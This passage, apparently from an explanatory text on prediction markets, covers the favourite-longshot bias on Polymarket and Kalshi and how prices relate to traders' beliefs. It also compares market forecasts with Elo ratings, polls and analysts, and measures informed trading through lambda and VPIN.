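An exchange has no bookmaker's margin to remove, but the favourite-longshot bias appears there too. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, compiled every trade on Polymarket's first exchange contract from November 2022 to April 2026. About 238 million trades in settled markets gave these average returns, before fees:

| Price band | Average price | Return per contract | Return on price |
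|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00–0.10 | 5.2¢ | −0.23¢ | −4.4% |
| $0.10–0.20 | 15.2¢ | −0.19¢ | −1.3% |
| $0.20–0.30 | 25.3¢ | −0.32¢ | −1.3% |
| $0.30–0.40 | 35.3¢ | −0.05¢ | −0.1% |
| $0.40–0.50 | 45.1¢ | +0.26¢ | +0.6% |
| $0.50–0.60 | 55.2¢ | +0.15¢ | +0.3% |
| $0.60–0.70 | 65.3¢ | +0.47¢ | +0.7% |
| $0.70–0.80 | 75.3¢ | +0.76¢ | +1.0% |
| $0.80–0.90 | 85.2¢ | +0.98¢ | +1.2% |
| $0.90–1.00 | 95.2¢ | +0.56¢ | +0.6% |

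The error in every band is less than one cent. But the number of trades makes these averages look more certain than they are, because all the trades in one market depend on a single outcome and the busiest markets count most.

Small errors in probability become large percentage losses when the price is low. A contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% on average. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers: The Economics of the Kalshi Prediction Market*, followed 46,282 contracts up to April 2025 and found that buyers at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Yet their regression implies that a YES contract priced at 10 cents was worth about 8.6 cents, and one at 90 cents about 91.3. Kalshi's minimum price was also 1 cent, so anyone who bought a contract with no chance of winning lost everything,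 even if it was overpriced by only one point.

The bias was present at every level of trading volume, so choosing busy markets is not a way round it.

### Overpriced YES contracts

The favourite-longshot bias affects YES and NO alike, but some Kalshi markets also overprice YES. Bartlett and O'Hara averaged the YES prices in each market over the first 80% of its trading life, before prices converged on the result, and compared these averages with how often YES won. In single-name markets, YES was too expensive in every ten-cent band, by 4.5 points in the average market. Contracts priced in the forties settled at YES 37% of the time, 8.6 points less than their prices implied. In broad-based markets, the average gap was 0.2 points.

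Bartlett and O’Hara also cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether somebody would say a particular word. YES bets with an implied probability of 50% won only about 40% of the time.

A correction for longshot bias would raise a YES price of 80 cents, but in a single-name market the correction should lower it. The right correction therefore depends on the kind of market as well as the price.

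Traders could in principle remove the bias by selling YES. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that someone who took only the maker's side of YES purchases in single-name markets would have earned $9.91 million before fees, compared with $4.58 million for makers who took both sides. But the seller's profits would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. The fifth of markets with the worst results for the seller all settled at YES, and those are the markets where the seller is most likely to have been trading against informed buyers.

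Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that biases will decline. The favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024. But in single-name markets, takers were on the losing side more and more often from late 2024 to early 2026, as trading grew.

A probability that is wrong by d raises the expected Brier score by d², so an error of one point adds 0.0001 and one of 8.6 points adds 0.0074. Correctly giving every favourite a 60% chance instead of 50% lowers the expected score by 0.01. For most contracts, then, the bias is trivial compared with the information in the price. It matters in closely contested single-name markets. It also matters for the study of rare events, because a 5-cent price on a 3% chance overstates the risk by two-thirds.

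### Why longshots cost too much

Shin's insiders are only one possible cause of the bias. Bettors may enjoy a small chance of a big win. They may also overestimate small probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky argued in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people judge risks.

Whelan offers an explanation that needs neither. In his model, a single bookmaker faces bettors who disagree, the most optimistic of whom overestimate an outcome's chance by six points. That is a large exaggeration of a 10% chance but a small one of an 80% chance, so the bookmaker can offer much worse value on the longshot and still find customers. The average payout on a $1 bet is

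√((1 − c) × p/(p + 0.06))

where p is the true chance and c reflects the bookmaker's costs. With c at 0.025, the payout is 78 cents on a 10% chance and 95 cents on an 80% chance, which is close to what football bettors actually receive.

If bookmakers' market power causes the bias, competition should reduce it. Whelan found no bias of this kind in US bookmakers' odds on professional basketball and baseball, and thinks firms price those sports competitively because their many games bring customers back. This suggests that competition helps, but Whelan shows in separate work that the bias can survive among competing bookmakers if they dislike risk and their customers disagree.

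Data from Kalshi provide some evidence that traders misjudge probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues could explain why takers did worse than makers by assuming that takers held more extreme beliefs. But makers lost money on cheap contracts too. To reproduce that, the researchers also had to assume in their model that traders slightly overestimated small chances.

### Whether a price is an average belief

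A contract's price need not equal traders' average belief, though people often describe it that way. The economist Charles Manski showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). He considered traders who are indifferent to risk and who each put a fixed budget entirely on the side they think is underpriced, and he assumed that the size of traders' budgets is unrelated to their beliefs.

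At a price of 75 cents, $75 buys 100 YES contracts and $25 buys 100 NO contracts. Since every YES contract is paired with a NO contract, three times as much money must be on YES. Three-quarters of the traders must therefore believe that the chance of the event is above 75%. In general, the price equals the share of traders who believe the chance is higher than the price.

Manski applied this to a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in early October 2002. If the optimists thought the chance was barely over 75% and everyone else thought it was zero, the average belief was about 56%. If the optimists were certain and everyone else put the chance just under 75%, the average was about 94%. For a price p, the average belief can lie between p² and 2p − p², a range that is widest at 50 cents.

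The range stays the same if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards the price. Manski suggested that asking informed people for their probabilities might work better. A survey can also include people who don't trade, and it can show how much opinions differ, which a price cannot.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people would bet everything they have on a slight disagreement. They gave traders logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more money. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

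y × (q − p)/(p(1 − p))

contracts, or sells if the result is negative. The stake grows in proportion to the disagreement with the price, so purchases and sales balance exactly where p is the average belief. If wealth and beliefs are related, p becomes an average weighted by wealth.

Under other attitudes to risk, the price need not exactly equal traders' average belief, but it is usually close. When beliefs were spread evenly over a ten-point range, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap was typically within a percentage point, though it was larger for traders who didn't mind risk. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out, especially for prices near $0 or $1.

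On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of people thought he was the more likely winner. Across all the models tested, including Manski's, the average belief about Bush's chance of winning that fit both figures ranged from 54% to 59%.

They also used a contest in which about 1,300 players per game gave probabilities for American football results. Market prices were close to the players' average probability but tended to be slightly further from 50%.

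Wolfers and Zitzewitz's argument is stronger for typical markets, because Manski's extreme cases need both unusual traders and sharply divided opinions. But neither side's result is enough for forecasting, since the average belief may be wrong. Comparing past prices with outcomes is a more direct test, and it shows errors much smaller than Manski's range would allow.

### Spreads, fees and money tied up

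The last trade on an exchange may have been at either the bid or the offer. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. The best bid for YES was 28 cents and the best offer was 32, so the midpoint was 30. Kalshi displayed a 28% chance because the last trade was at 28 cents. A purchase at 32 cents would have raised the displayed chance by four points without any news. On the Kalshi markets that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, takers paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint on average. Using the last trade can therefore introduce a larger error than the favourite-longshot bias.

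Fees stop some people with useful information from trading when the price is close to their own estimate. Under the formula in force until April 2025, a taker on Kalshi paid a fee of 0.07 × p × (1 − p) per contract, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. Someone who thought the chance was 51% had no reason to buy at that price. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, points out that if traders are right on average, fees keep out the people with the most accurate beliefs.

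In Whelan's model, a flat one-cent fee lowers the prices of extreme longshots to as much as about 15% below their true chances, because the fee deters their buyers most. Under Kalshi's formula, which charges less on cheap contracts, the distortion shrinks to about 3%. Fees of this kind therefore can't explain why longshots are overpriced, though they add to buyers' losses.

A distant settlement date can keep the price of a longshot too high. Suppose an event is certain not to happen, the contract settles in a year and a savings account pays 5%. Someone who sells YES at 3 cents must set aside the other 97 cents for the year to earn 3.1%, less than the savings account pays. Nobody has a reason to sell until the price reaches about 4.8 cents, so a worthless contract can look like a 5% chance. Interest on the money set aside would remove the effect.

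Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen (2013) found this pattern on InTrade, an earlier exchange, in contracts far from closing, but no significant bias in contracts near closing. Kalshi's longshots were overpriced even in the last ten days, when interest hardly matters, so something other than interest must explain the overpricing there.

Some people also buy contracts as insurance. A builder who would lose work in a recession might pay 24 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if one occurs, even if the chance is only 20%, because the builder would need the money most then. If enough traders bought for this reason, the price would overstate the chance of a recession even if everyone knew the true figure. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledged this possibility in *Prediction Markets* (2004) but set it aside, noting that the sums traded were typically small. Few people need insurance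 against a football result, but ignoring insurance buying is less safe for economic contracts now that institutions trade on Kalshi.

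## How market prices compare with ratings, polls and experts

A price can forecast better than a rating simply because traders have read the rating. Comparing their scores shows which forecast is better, but not whether the worse one contains information the better one lacks. To test this, researchers regress the outcomes of many events on the rating alone, on the market probability alone, and on both together.

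### What a rating adds to the odds

With both forecasts included, the regression is

result = a + b × rating forecast + c × market probability

If the price already reflects everything useful in the rating, b will be close to zero, and adding the rating to a regression that already includes the market probability will barely raise R-squared. R-squared will rise noticeably if traders have overlooked something in the rating.

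Whelan ran these regressions on European league football matches from 11 countries. The dataset includes average odds for 151,254 matches. The outcome in each regression was the home side's result on the Elo scale, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

| Forecast | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Elo ratings of the two teams | 0.0911 |
| Normalised probabilities from the odds | 0.1213 |
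| Both | 0.1216 |

Adding the odds to Elo raises R-squared by 0.0305. Adding Elo to the odds raises it by 0.0003, about a hundredth as much.

All three figures are low because luck has a large effect on football results. To express the gains in percentage points, we can multiply each gain in R-squared by the variance of the results, about 0.18 on this scale, which gives the average squared change in the forecast, and then take the square root. Adding the odds to Elo changes the expected result by about 7 percentage points in a typical match (√(0.0305 × 0.18) ≈ 0.07), while adding Elo to the odds changes it by about 0.7 points. In a sample of this size, even the smaller gain is probably not due to chance, so the odds may not use past results perfectly. However, a correction of 0.7 points would not cover the bookmaker's margin.

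### Tests in other sports and leagues

According to the literature review in *How well do Elo-based ratings predict professional tennis matches?*, Hvattum and Arntzen's 2010 paper, *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, found that bookmakers' odds predicted English football results better than Elo ratings did, and that Elo ratings predicted them better than econometric models.

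*Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) covers 17 seasons of the four big US leagues. It compares odds with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives team i a chance of π_i/(π_i + π_j) of beating team j, where each π is a team's strength estimated from earlier results. Elo uses the same curve, with strengths on a logarithmic scale. The simplest forecast in the comparison gives every home team the same chance of winning, equal to the share of games that home teams have won so far that season. The Brier scores below are for the second half of each season.

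| League | Games | Home share only | Bradley-Terry | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 9,695 | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| American football (NFL) | 2,124 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.203 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 9,478 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 19,301 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.239 |

The odds predicted results better than the Bradley-Terry model in every league, but this version of the model is a weak comparison because it ignores home advantage and previous seasons. By the middle of an NFL season each team has played only about eight games, so the model can rate an unbeaten team as almost certain to win. It still picked 63% of NFL winners. Giving each of its picks a flat 63% chance would have scored 0.233, compared with the model's own 0.245 (lower is better). Much of the model's deficit in the NFL therefore came from overconfidence, which a better rating system would avoid.

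The same paper reprints results from a 1997 study by Stern, in which the models had more information. In the NFL, oddsmakers picked 67% of winners and a model that used past scores picked 65%. In baseball, the model picked 56% and oddsmakers 55%, but those results cover only one season of one league.

A stronger rating system also came close to the market in Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*. They began with Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. They then added home advantage, winning margins, a measure of which side dominated play, and adjustments at the points in the year when squads change. On the English Premier League seasons from 2013/14 to 2015/16, which they had kept back for testing, the results were:

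| Forecast | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Glicko-2 | 0.1654 | – |
| Improved version | 0.1587 | 0.9928 |
| Market odds | 0.1543 | 0.9795 |

The improved system's Brier score was 2.8% worse than the market's. Measured by log-loss, the improved ratings beat a forecast that gave each result a one-third chance by 89% as much as the market did.

The tennis study also compared official rankings, using every singles match at five Grand Slam tournaments between 2018 and 2020. The rankings forecast poorly throughout. They add up points for progress in tournaments over the past 52 weeks, whereas Elo also accounts for the strength of each opponent.

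The study also searched for the mix of overall Elo, Elo on the same playing surface and betting odds that gave the lowest Brier score. The weight on the odds in that mix shows how much the ratings could add.

| Tournament | Best mix of Elo ratings | Best mix with odds | Weight on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon 2018–19, men | 0.196 | 0.183 | 86% |
| Wimbledon 2018–19, women | 0.203 | 0.201 | 80% |
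| French Open 2019, men | 0.163 | 0.155 | 85% |
| French Open 2019, women | 0.201 | 0.180 | 100% |
| US Open 2019, men | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0% |
| US Open 2019, women | 0.197 | 0.197 | 82% |
| Australian Open 2020, men | 0.169 | 0.158 | 100% |
| Australian Open 2020, women | 0.189 | 0.187 | 100% |

The odds received at least 80% of the weight in seven of the eight groups. Each Grand Slam has only 127 singles matches per sex, so one outlier such as the men's US Open is unsurprising.

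Some of the study's other results favour Elo, though they are weak evidence that Elo ratings contained information missing from the odds. Betting whenever Elo gave a player a better chance than the odds did would have made a profit of between 0.3% and 13.3% in each of the eight groups. But the study used the mix of Elo ratings that made the most money on those same matches, and it assumed that the bettor always got the best odds from any bookmaker.

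Published experts have done much worse than ratings. *Sports forecasting* (Spann and Skiera, 2009) compared tipsters with betting odds and a prediction market over three seasons of Germany's top football division. *Sports Forecasting* (Kendall, 2012), a blog post about the study, gives the figures for the 678 matches that all three covered. The market's forecasts were right in 54.3% of them, the odds' in 53.7% and the tipsters' in 42.6%. Always picking the home side would have been right in 50.9%.

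The gap between the market and the bookmakers' odds amounts to four matches, so the bookmakers did about as well as the market. Nearly all the other sports results use bookmakers' odds, and they show that ratings predict less accurately than bookmakers do. Because bookmakers set prices using their own judgment as well as the bets they receive, these results don't directly show that ratings do worse than the bets alone.

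### How large the advantage is

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, agreed that markets usually win, but argued that the margin is too small to matter for most purposes. Their main test set the Las Vegas betting market for American football against much simpler forecasts. One was a formula that gave the home side a chance of

0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2

where 0.58 is the share of games that home sides win, and R_A and R_B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home side and the visitors won. A home side with ten wins, playing visitors with six, would have a 70.5% chance.

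Another source of forecasts was Probability Sports, an online contest that paid cash prizes for accurate probabilities. Goel and colleagues averaged 1.4 million entries covering 2,017 games. They also converted every forecast into an expected points difference and calculated its typical error (the square root of the average squared error). The last column below converts those errors into the share of variation that each forecast accounts for, beyond home advantage.

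| Forecast | Typical error | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 13.3 points | 16% |
| Probability Sports average | 13.4 points | 15% |
| Win-loss formula | 13.7 points | 11% |
| Home advantage only | 14.5 points | 0% |

The formula's error was 3% larger than the market's, and the contest's was 1% larger. Yet the market accounted for about 50% more of the variation than the formula did. The choice of measure explains much of the apparent disagreement with Whelan, who wrote that odds "far out-perform" Elo. By Goel and colleagues' measure, the typical error of the odds in Whelan's data was only 1.7% smaller than Elo's.

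Goel and colleagues also ran a much cheaper poll. Each week of the 2008 season, they paid 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, three cents per forecast, with no reward for being right. They averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. The poll's typical error in probability was 0.47, against 0.46 for the market. Its probabilities were less well calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by about ten points, compared with two for the market. The poll's probabilities were therefore useful but distorted, whereas the contest's self-selected, motivated entrants nearly matched the market. The paper also cites Healy and others, who found that repeatedly polling a group was more robust than a market when few people took part or there were many possible outcomes.

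Sport may be a poor test of forecasters because it is designed to be unpredictable, which leaves little room for any of them to stand out. Goel and colleagues therefore studied films, whose revenues differ enormously. For 97 releases, they compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, with a model that used only the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches for each film. The model predicted revenue almost as well as the market. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error was 0.69 for the model, 0.65 for the market and 1.90 for predicting the average every time, so the model accounted for about 87% of the variation and the market for 88%.

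The results also support the market in one test of whether it was biased for or against particular teams. Adding the two teams' identities to a regression that already included the Las Vegas forecast left the typical error unchanged at 13.3 points.

Whether a small gain in accuracy matters depends on how the forecast is used. Goel and colleagues thought a few per cent would seldom matter in business or policy, where a forecast is one input among many and decisions are infrequent. That seems right for a company choosing between two products, but it is wrong for a bettor. A bettor who relies on Elo and is typically 7 percentage points off might pay 50 cents for a contract worth 43, losing 14% of the stake on average.

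It is also wrong for insurers and others who estimate rare risks, because a tiny difference in Brier score can mean a large proportional error, as it does with longshots.

### Company earnings

In September 2025, Polymarket began listing contracts on whether a company's quarterly earnings per share would beat analysts' average forecast. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies the 299 contracts from the first two months. It counts a price above 50 cents as a forecast that the company would beat the analysts' average. One day before the announcement, these forecasts were right 77% of the time, compared with 62% for analysts. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* gives the market's figure as 78%.

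The analysts' 62% is a poor benchmark. Analysts forecast a dollar amount, while traders bet on whether the company will exceed the analysts' average forecast, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues had to infer whether analysts expected a beat. They counted upward revisions after the contract opened as predicting a beat and downward revisions as predicting a miss. But an analyst who raises a forecast from $1.20 to $1.22 may be reporting a change in costs, not predicting a beat. The researchers could score only 171 companies this way.

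A more demanding benchmark is to predict "beat" every time. Companies beat the average forecast 74% of the time in this sample, so this rule would have been only three percentage points less accurate than the market, a difference of about nine contracts. The rate had been close to 74% for years, and a common explanation is that analysts keep their forecasts low to please the companies' managers. A week before the announcement, the market was right only 68% of the time, less often than the rule.

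Counting right and wrong calls understates how useful the market was, because it treats a price of 51 cents like one of 95 cents. The prices did distinguish between companies. When the price was below 50 cents on the day before, the company missed about 60% of the time, compared with 26% overall. The spread of the prices and the study's regression of results on prices imply a Brier score of about 0.165, which is better than the 0.192 from giving every company a 74% chance.

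A separate analysis by the brokerage Wolfe Research reached a similar conclusion. According to JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street*, companies missed earnings estimates 44% of the time when Polymarket users bet on a miss, compared with a historic rate of 18%. When users were very confident that a company would beat estimates, it did so 90% of the time, compared with a norm of 81%.

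Gómez-Cram and colleagues also used the movement of a company's shares on its earnings announcement to test whether prediction market prices contained information beyond the analysts' forecasts. They measured the analysts' surprise as actual earnings minus forecast earnings, divided by the share price. For the prediction market, the surprise was the outcome, coded 1 or 0, minus the contract price.

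| Surprise in the regression | R-squared for share returns |
|---|---|
| Analysts' | 0.036 |
| Market's | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.058 |

Each measure adds a good deal to the other, whereas Elo ratings do not add much to football odds. But the two surprises also differ in form, since the analysts' measure records how far earnings were from the forecast and the market's records whether they were above or below the contract's threshold. Share prices may respond to both, so some of the gain from combining them could appear even if traders and analysts had the same information. Entering the outcome and the contract price separately would have made a cleaner test.

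The working paper *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* found that Kalshi's prices for inflation, jobs and interest rates compare well with the usual forecasts, according to InGame, a betting trade publication.

### Elections

A poll measures how people intend to vote, while a contract price estimates a candidate's chance of winning. Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) gives the example of an electorate of 100 people who always vote and always tell pollsters the truth. If 51 of them support candidate A, a poll showing A at 51% and a market price near 100% would both be correct.

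Real polls contain error, so the conversion is less extreme. If 51% of 1,000 randomly chosen voters support A, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which gives A roughly a 74% chance of being ahead. Unrepresentative samples and changes of mind before the vote bring that chance closer to 50%. Election forecasters' models allow for all of this, so a market price should have to beat their forecasts.

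Whether polls or markets appear more accurate can depend on how researchers convert polls into forecasts. Goel and colleagues describe work by Erikson and Wlezien, who objected to studies in which the Iowa market had beaten raw polls. A poll lead months before the vote predicts the result less reliably than the same lead on the last day. Once Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls for this, the polls forecast better than the market.

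Supporters of markets often cite the 2024 US presidential election, but one result cannot establish whether the markets or the polls gave the better forecast. On the eve of the vote, according to Gomez-Cram, Donald Trump had about a 55% chance on Polymarket and 52% on Kalshi, while a *New York Times* poll had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead. Trump won. A 55% forecast still left him a nearly even chance of losing, and its Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.25 for calling the race even (lower is better).

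Prediction markets had a mixed record in 2026 elections. In the Texas Democratic primary for the Senate, a polling average had Jasmine Crockett ahead for nearly the whole campaign. Lovinger (2026), in *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*, reports that traders put her chances below 40% within a week of her entering the race and kept them there for much of the race. James Talarico won. The markets were wrong about the Republican primary held the same day. Later in the year, election results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin also went against the markets' forecasts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

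The November 2026 midterms provided many more races. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that markets largely did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. That comparison has the flaw described above, because it compares raw polls with probabilities. A *New York Times* analysis made a fairer comparison, between markets and forecasts that turn polls and other indicators into odds. As quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), it found that markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near Election Day, "as forecasts and polling became stale".

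This is better evidence than the Texas primary or the 2024 election, though it comes from one national vote. Errors in different races on the same night tend to go in the same direction, so a hundred races provide much less information than a hundred football matches. The result is also modest for the markets, because traders could read the forecasts for free and, for most of the campaign, their trading added nothing measurable to the forecasts.

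### Where the advantage comes from

Markets can beat a public rating because traders have private information, react faster to public news, or draw better conclusions from data that everyone has. Only private information is latent information in the sense used here, and a better score alone does not show which of the three is responsible.

Better modelling accounts for a good part of the market's advantage in football. Nguyen and Tran closed 61% of the gap in Brier score between standard Glicko-2 and the market by improving their ratings using only public data on match results, match statistics and the calendar. An analyst who compared the market only with standard Glicko-2 might have attributed the whole gap to private information. The remaining 39% is an upper limit on what private information contributed in those matches, since it also includes public team news and any modelling that Nguyen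 and Tran did not try. Modelling also explains the bookmakers' correct guess about empty stadiums during the pandemic, because nobody had private data on matches that had not yet been played.

A market's speed is easiest to see when the time of the news is known. Goel and colleagues recount that the price of the Iowa market's contract on Colin Powell winning the 1996 Republican nomination collapsed within minutes of his scheduling a press conference. Traders had correctly guessed that he would withdraw.

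Gómez-Cram and colleagues describe a similar case involving Tesla. At about 9:00 a.m. on October 2, 2025, the company announced that it had delivered more cars than analysts expected. The price of a contract on its earnings rose from 44 cents at 9:02 to 68 cents at 9:14 and 80 cents at 9:53. Analysts then raised their forecasts. Across all the contracts, price increases over periods of 6 to 120 hours tended to come before analysts raised their forecasts.

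Tesla's announcement was public, so the traders' advantage over the analysts was speed. They were also wrong, because Tesla's earnings fell short. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found some sign that traders regularly make this mistake. When a price rose by ten cents in the last few days before an announcement, companies beat the forecast about 4.5 percentage points less often than the final price implied. The pattern was barely statistically significant, and it faded when the researchers measured price changes over a longer period.

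In sport, a rating that changes only after a match misses news that arrives during the week. Whelan compared odds at different times before 1,120 Premier League matches and 3,669 NBA games, and found that they kept improving into the final hour. The improvement was modest, and most of the useful information was already in the odds a day or two before the start. Late odds reflect announced line-ups as well as late bets, so the improvement need not come from private information. Studies cited by Whelan show that bookmakers adjust their odds very quickly to public news, such as a club's announcement that a star player is injured.

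To isolate private information, a researcher would have to give the rating the same public news as the traders, update it at the same moment and use the best available model. The researcher could then attribute any remaining market advantage to private information with more confidence. None of the comparisons above does all of this. The midterm comparison comes closest to testing the market against a good public model, and there the market did better only when the forecast's data was out of date.

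One finding about earnings hints at private information. According to JBizNews, researchers from London Business School and Yale found that Polymarket's earnings prices were more accurate for companies audited by one accounting firm, which they declined to name. Auditors see a company's figures before the public does, so a leak would explain the pattern. But that firm's clients may also have steadier earnings, which would make them easier for anyone to forecast. And if the researchers compared several auditors, one of them had to rank first. A stronger test would check whether analysts also found the same auditor's clients easier to forecast, and whether the advantage persisted in the following quarters.

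## Measuring the information in order flow

Accuracy scores can show that prices predicted outcomes better than a rating, but not whether traders with private information were the reason. Order flow allows a more direct test. If takers know something that makers don't, the price should rise when takers buy YES, fall when they buy NO, and stay at its new level. Researchers have measured this response in stocks for decades, and their methods work on event contracts after a few changes.

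### From single trades to lambda

Bartlett and O’Hara estimate lambda, the price impact in Kyle's model, separately for each Kalshi market:

1. Add up the net order flow over five minutes, giving each trade the direction of its taker.
2. Convert the first and last YES prices of the interval to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and take the difference.
3. Regress that difference on the net flow, using all the intervals with trades.

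The slope of the regression is lambda:

change in log-odds = a + λ × net flow

In the invented match contract, takers bought a net 750 contracts shortly after 14:00 and the price did not move. Three more invented intervals give enough data for a small regression:

| Interval | Net flow | First price | Last price | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00–14:05 | +750 | $0.54 | $0.54 | 0 |
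| 14:05–14:10 | +400 | $0.54 | $0.57 | +0.122 |
| 14:10–14:15 | −600 | $0.57 | $0.55 | −0.081 |
| 14:15–14:20 | −150 | $0.55 | $0.54 | −0.040 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.000097, so net purchases of 1,000 contracts go with a rise of 0.097 in log-odds, enough to move the price from 54 cents to about 56.4. Four intervals are far too few for a reliable estimate. Bartlett and O'Hara required at least 50, and only 14,801 of their 478,167 markets qualified, so their results on lambda cover only the busiest 3%.

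The conversion to log-odds is necessary because a price cannot go below zero or above $1. In the earlier example from Glosten and Milgrom's model, 20% of customers were informed and each purchase multiplied the odds by 1.5. That raised a price of 50 cents by 10 cents, but it would raise a price of 95 cents by only 1.6 cents. A regression in cents would therefore give the market at 95 cents a much lower lambda, even though the same share of its customers was informed. In log-odds, each purchase adds 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 1.5) at any price.

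### Lasting and passing impact

A large order can also move the price simply by using up the waiting offers, in which case the price should return once makers post new ones. Lawrence Glosten and Lawrence Harris published a method in 1988 for separating this passing impact from the lasting kind. It adds the change in net flow since the previous interval to the regression:

change in log-odds = a + γ1 × net flow + γ2 × (net flow − previous net flow)

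Suppose that γ1 is 0.00010 and γ2 is 0.00005. After a quiet interval, takers buy a net 1,000 contracts, and log-odds rise by 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. In the next interval, trading is balanced, so net flow drops from 1,000 to zero and log-odds fall by 0.05. The remaining 0.10 is the lasting impact, which researchers usually take as the sign of information.

On Kalshi, Bartlett and O'Hara found almost no temporary price impact. It averaged about zero and was statistically significant in 7% of markets, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. They think this is because Kalshi's market makers usually hold their positions until settlement. A stock dealer who has bought too much instead lowers the price to attract buyers, then raises it again.

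The length of the interval probably matters too. Qin and Yang applied a related method to individual trades on Polymarket and found that only 45% of the impact lasted in the median market. The price bounces between the bid and the offer from one trade to the next, which counts as temporary impact. Much of that movement cancels out over five minutes, so the two results may conflict less than they appear.

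### VPIN

VPIN stands for volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. Maureen O'Hara, one of the authors of the Kalshi study, introduced it with two colleagues in 2012. It ignores prices and measures how one-sided recent trading has been. The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume V and averages the imbalance over the last n of them:

VPIN = (1/n) × Σ |B − S| / V

B is the number of YES contracts that takers bought, and S is the number of NO contracts they bought. In the first five trades in the match contract, takers bought 1,000 YES contracts and 250 NO contracts. Treated as a single bucket, these trades give |1,000 − 250| / 1,250 = 0.6.

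VPIN's name fits Glosten and Milgrom's model, where the imbalance in a large bucket equals the share of customers who are informed. If 20% of customers are informed and YES is true, 60% of trades are purchases and 40% are sales, so the imbalance is 0.2. Real buckets can be one-sided for other reasons, such as holding few trades. A bucket with a single trade always has an imbalance of 1, and one with four equal trades in random directions has an average imbalance of 0.375. When Bartlett and O'Hara used the standard bucket size for stocks, the median bucket held seven contracts and the average VPIN was above 0.96.

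They switched to buckets of $500 and averaged over the latest 20. They measured volume in dollars because 1,000 contracts at 90 cents commit nine times as much money as 1,000 at 10 cents. They also restricted the analysis to buckets with an average price between 30 and 70 cents, because near the end of a market, when everyone can see the result coming, nearly all trades go the same way whether or not anyone has private information.

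Shared optimism also makes trading one-sided. In single-name markets, those about one company or person, YES purchases made up 60.9% of takers' volume. That alone would produce an imbalance of 0.22 in large buckets, slightly more than would result if a fifth of traders knew the outcome. A high VPIN therefore indicates that trading is one-sided, but explaining why requires other evidence.

### Price impact on Kalshi

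Bartlett and O'Hara mainly compare 15,516 single-name markets with 462,651 broad-based ones. A Tesla executive may know how many cars the company delivered this quarter, but nobody knows where the S&P 500 will close tomorrow. If lambda measures private information, it should be higher in single-name markets.

Lambda was higher in single-name markets than in broad-based ones by 0.000114 per contract, after adjusting for volume, price and volatility, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 10.88). Lambda in broad-based markets was roughly half that in single-name markets. At a price near 50 cents, net purchases of 1,000 contracts would move a single-name market almost three cents further than a comparable broad-based one. Much of this gap comes from lightly traded markets. Among the 857 markets with at least 500 active intervals, the difference in lambda was smaller, at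 0.000039, but still clearly above zero.

Lambda can be high without private information, so it should not be read as a direct measure of it. Weather markets had a higher lambda than single-name markets, although nobody has inside knowledge of tomorrow's temperature in Chicago. Weather traders follow the same forecasts, so many of them trade in the same direction at once when a forecast is revised, and in a thin market their orders move the price a lot.

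Bartlett and O'Hara dealt with this problem by using the final results to estimate lambda separately for intervals in which net flow favoured the eventual winner and those in which it favoured the loser. In single-name markets, lambda was 0.000567 when the flow was right and 0.000038 when it was wrong, so wrong-way flow barely moved the price. After the same kind of adjustments, prices in weather markets responded more to wrong-way flow than those in any other category.

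This is good evidence that flow and information are correlated in single-name markets, but the information need not be private. When a football team scores, takers buy its contract, the price rises and the team usually goes on to win. Public news would therefore create the same difference between right-way and wrong-way flow. Kalshi's sports markets have this difference, with a lambda of 0.000142 for right-way flow and about zero for wrong-way flow.

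### Two Super Bowl markets

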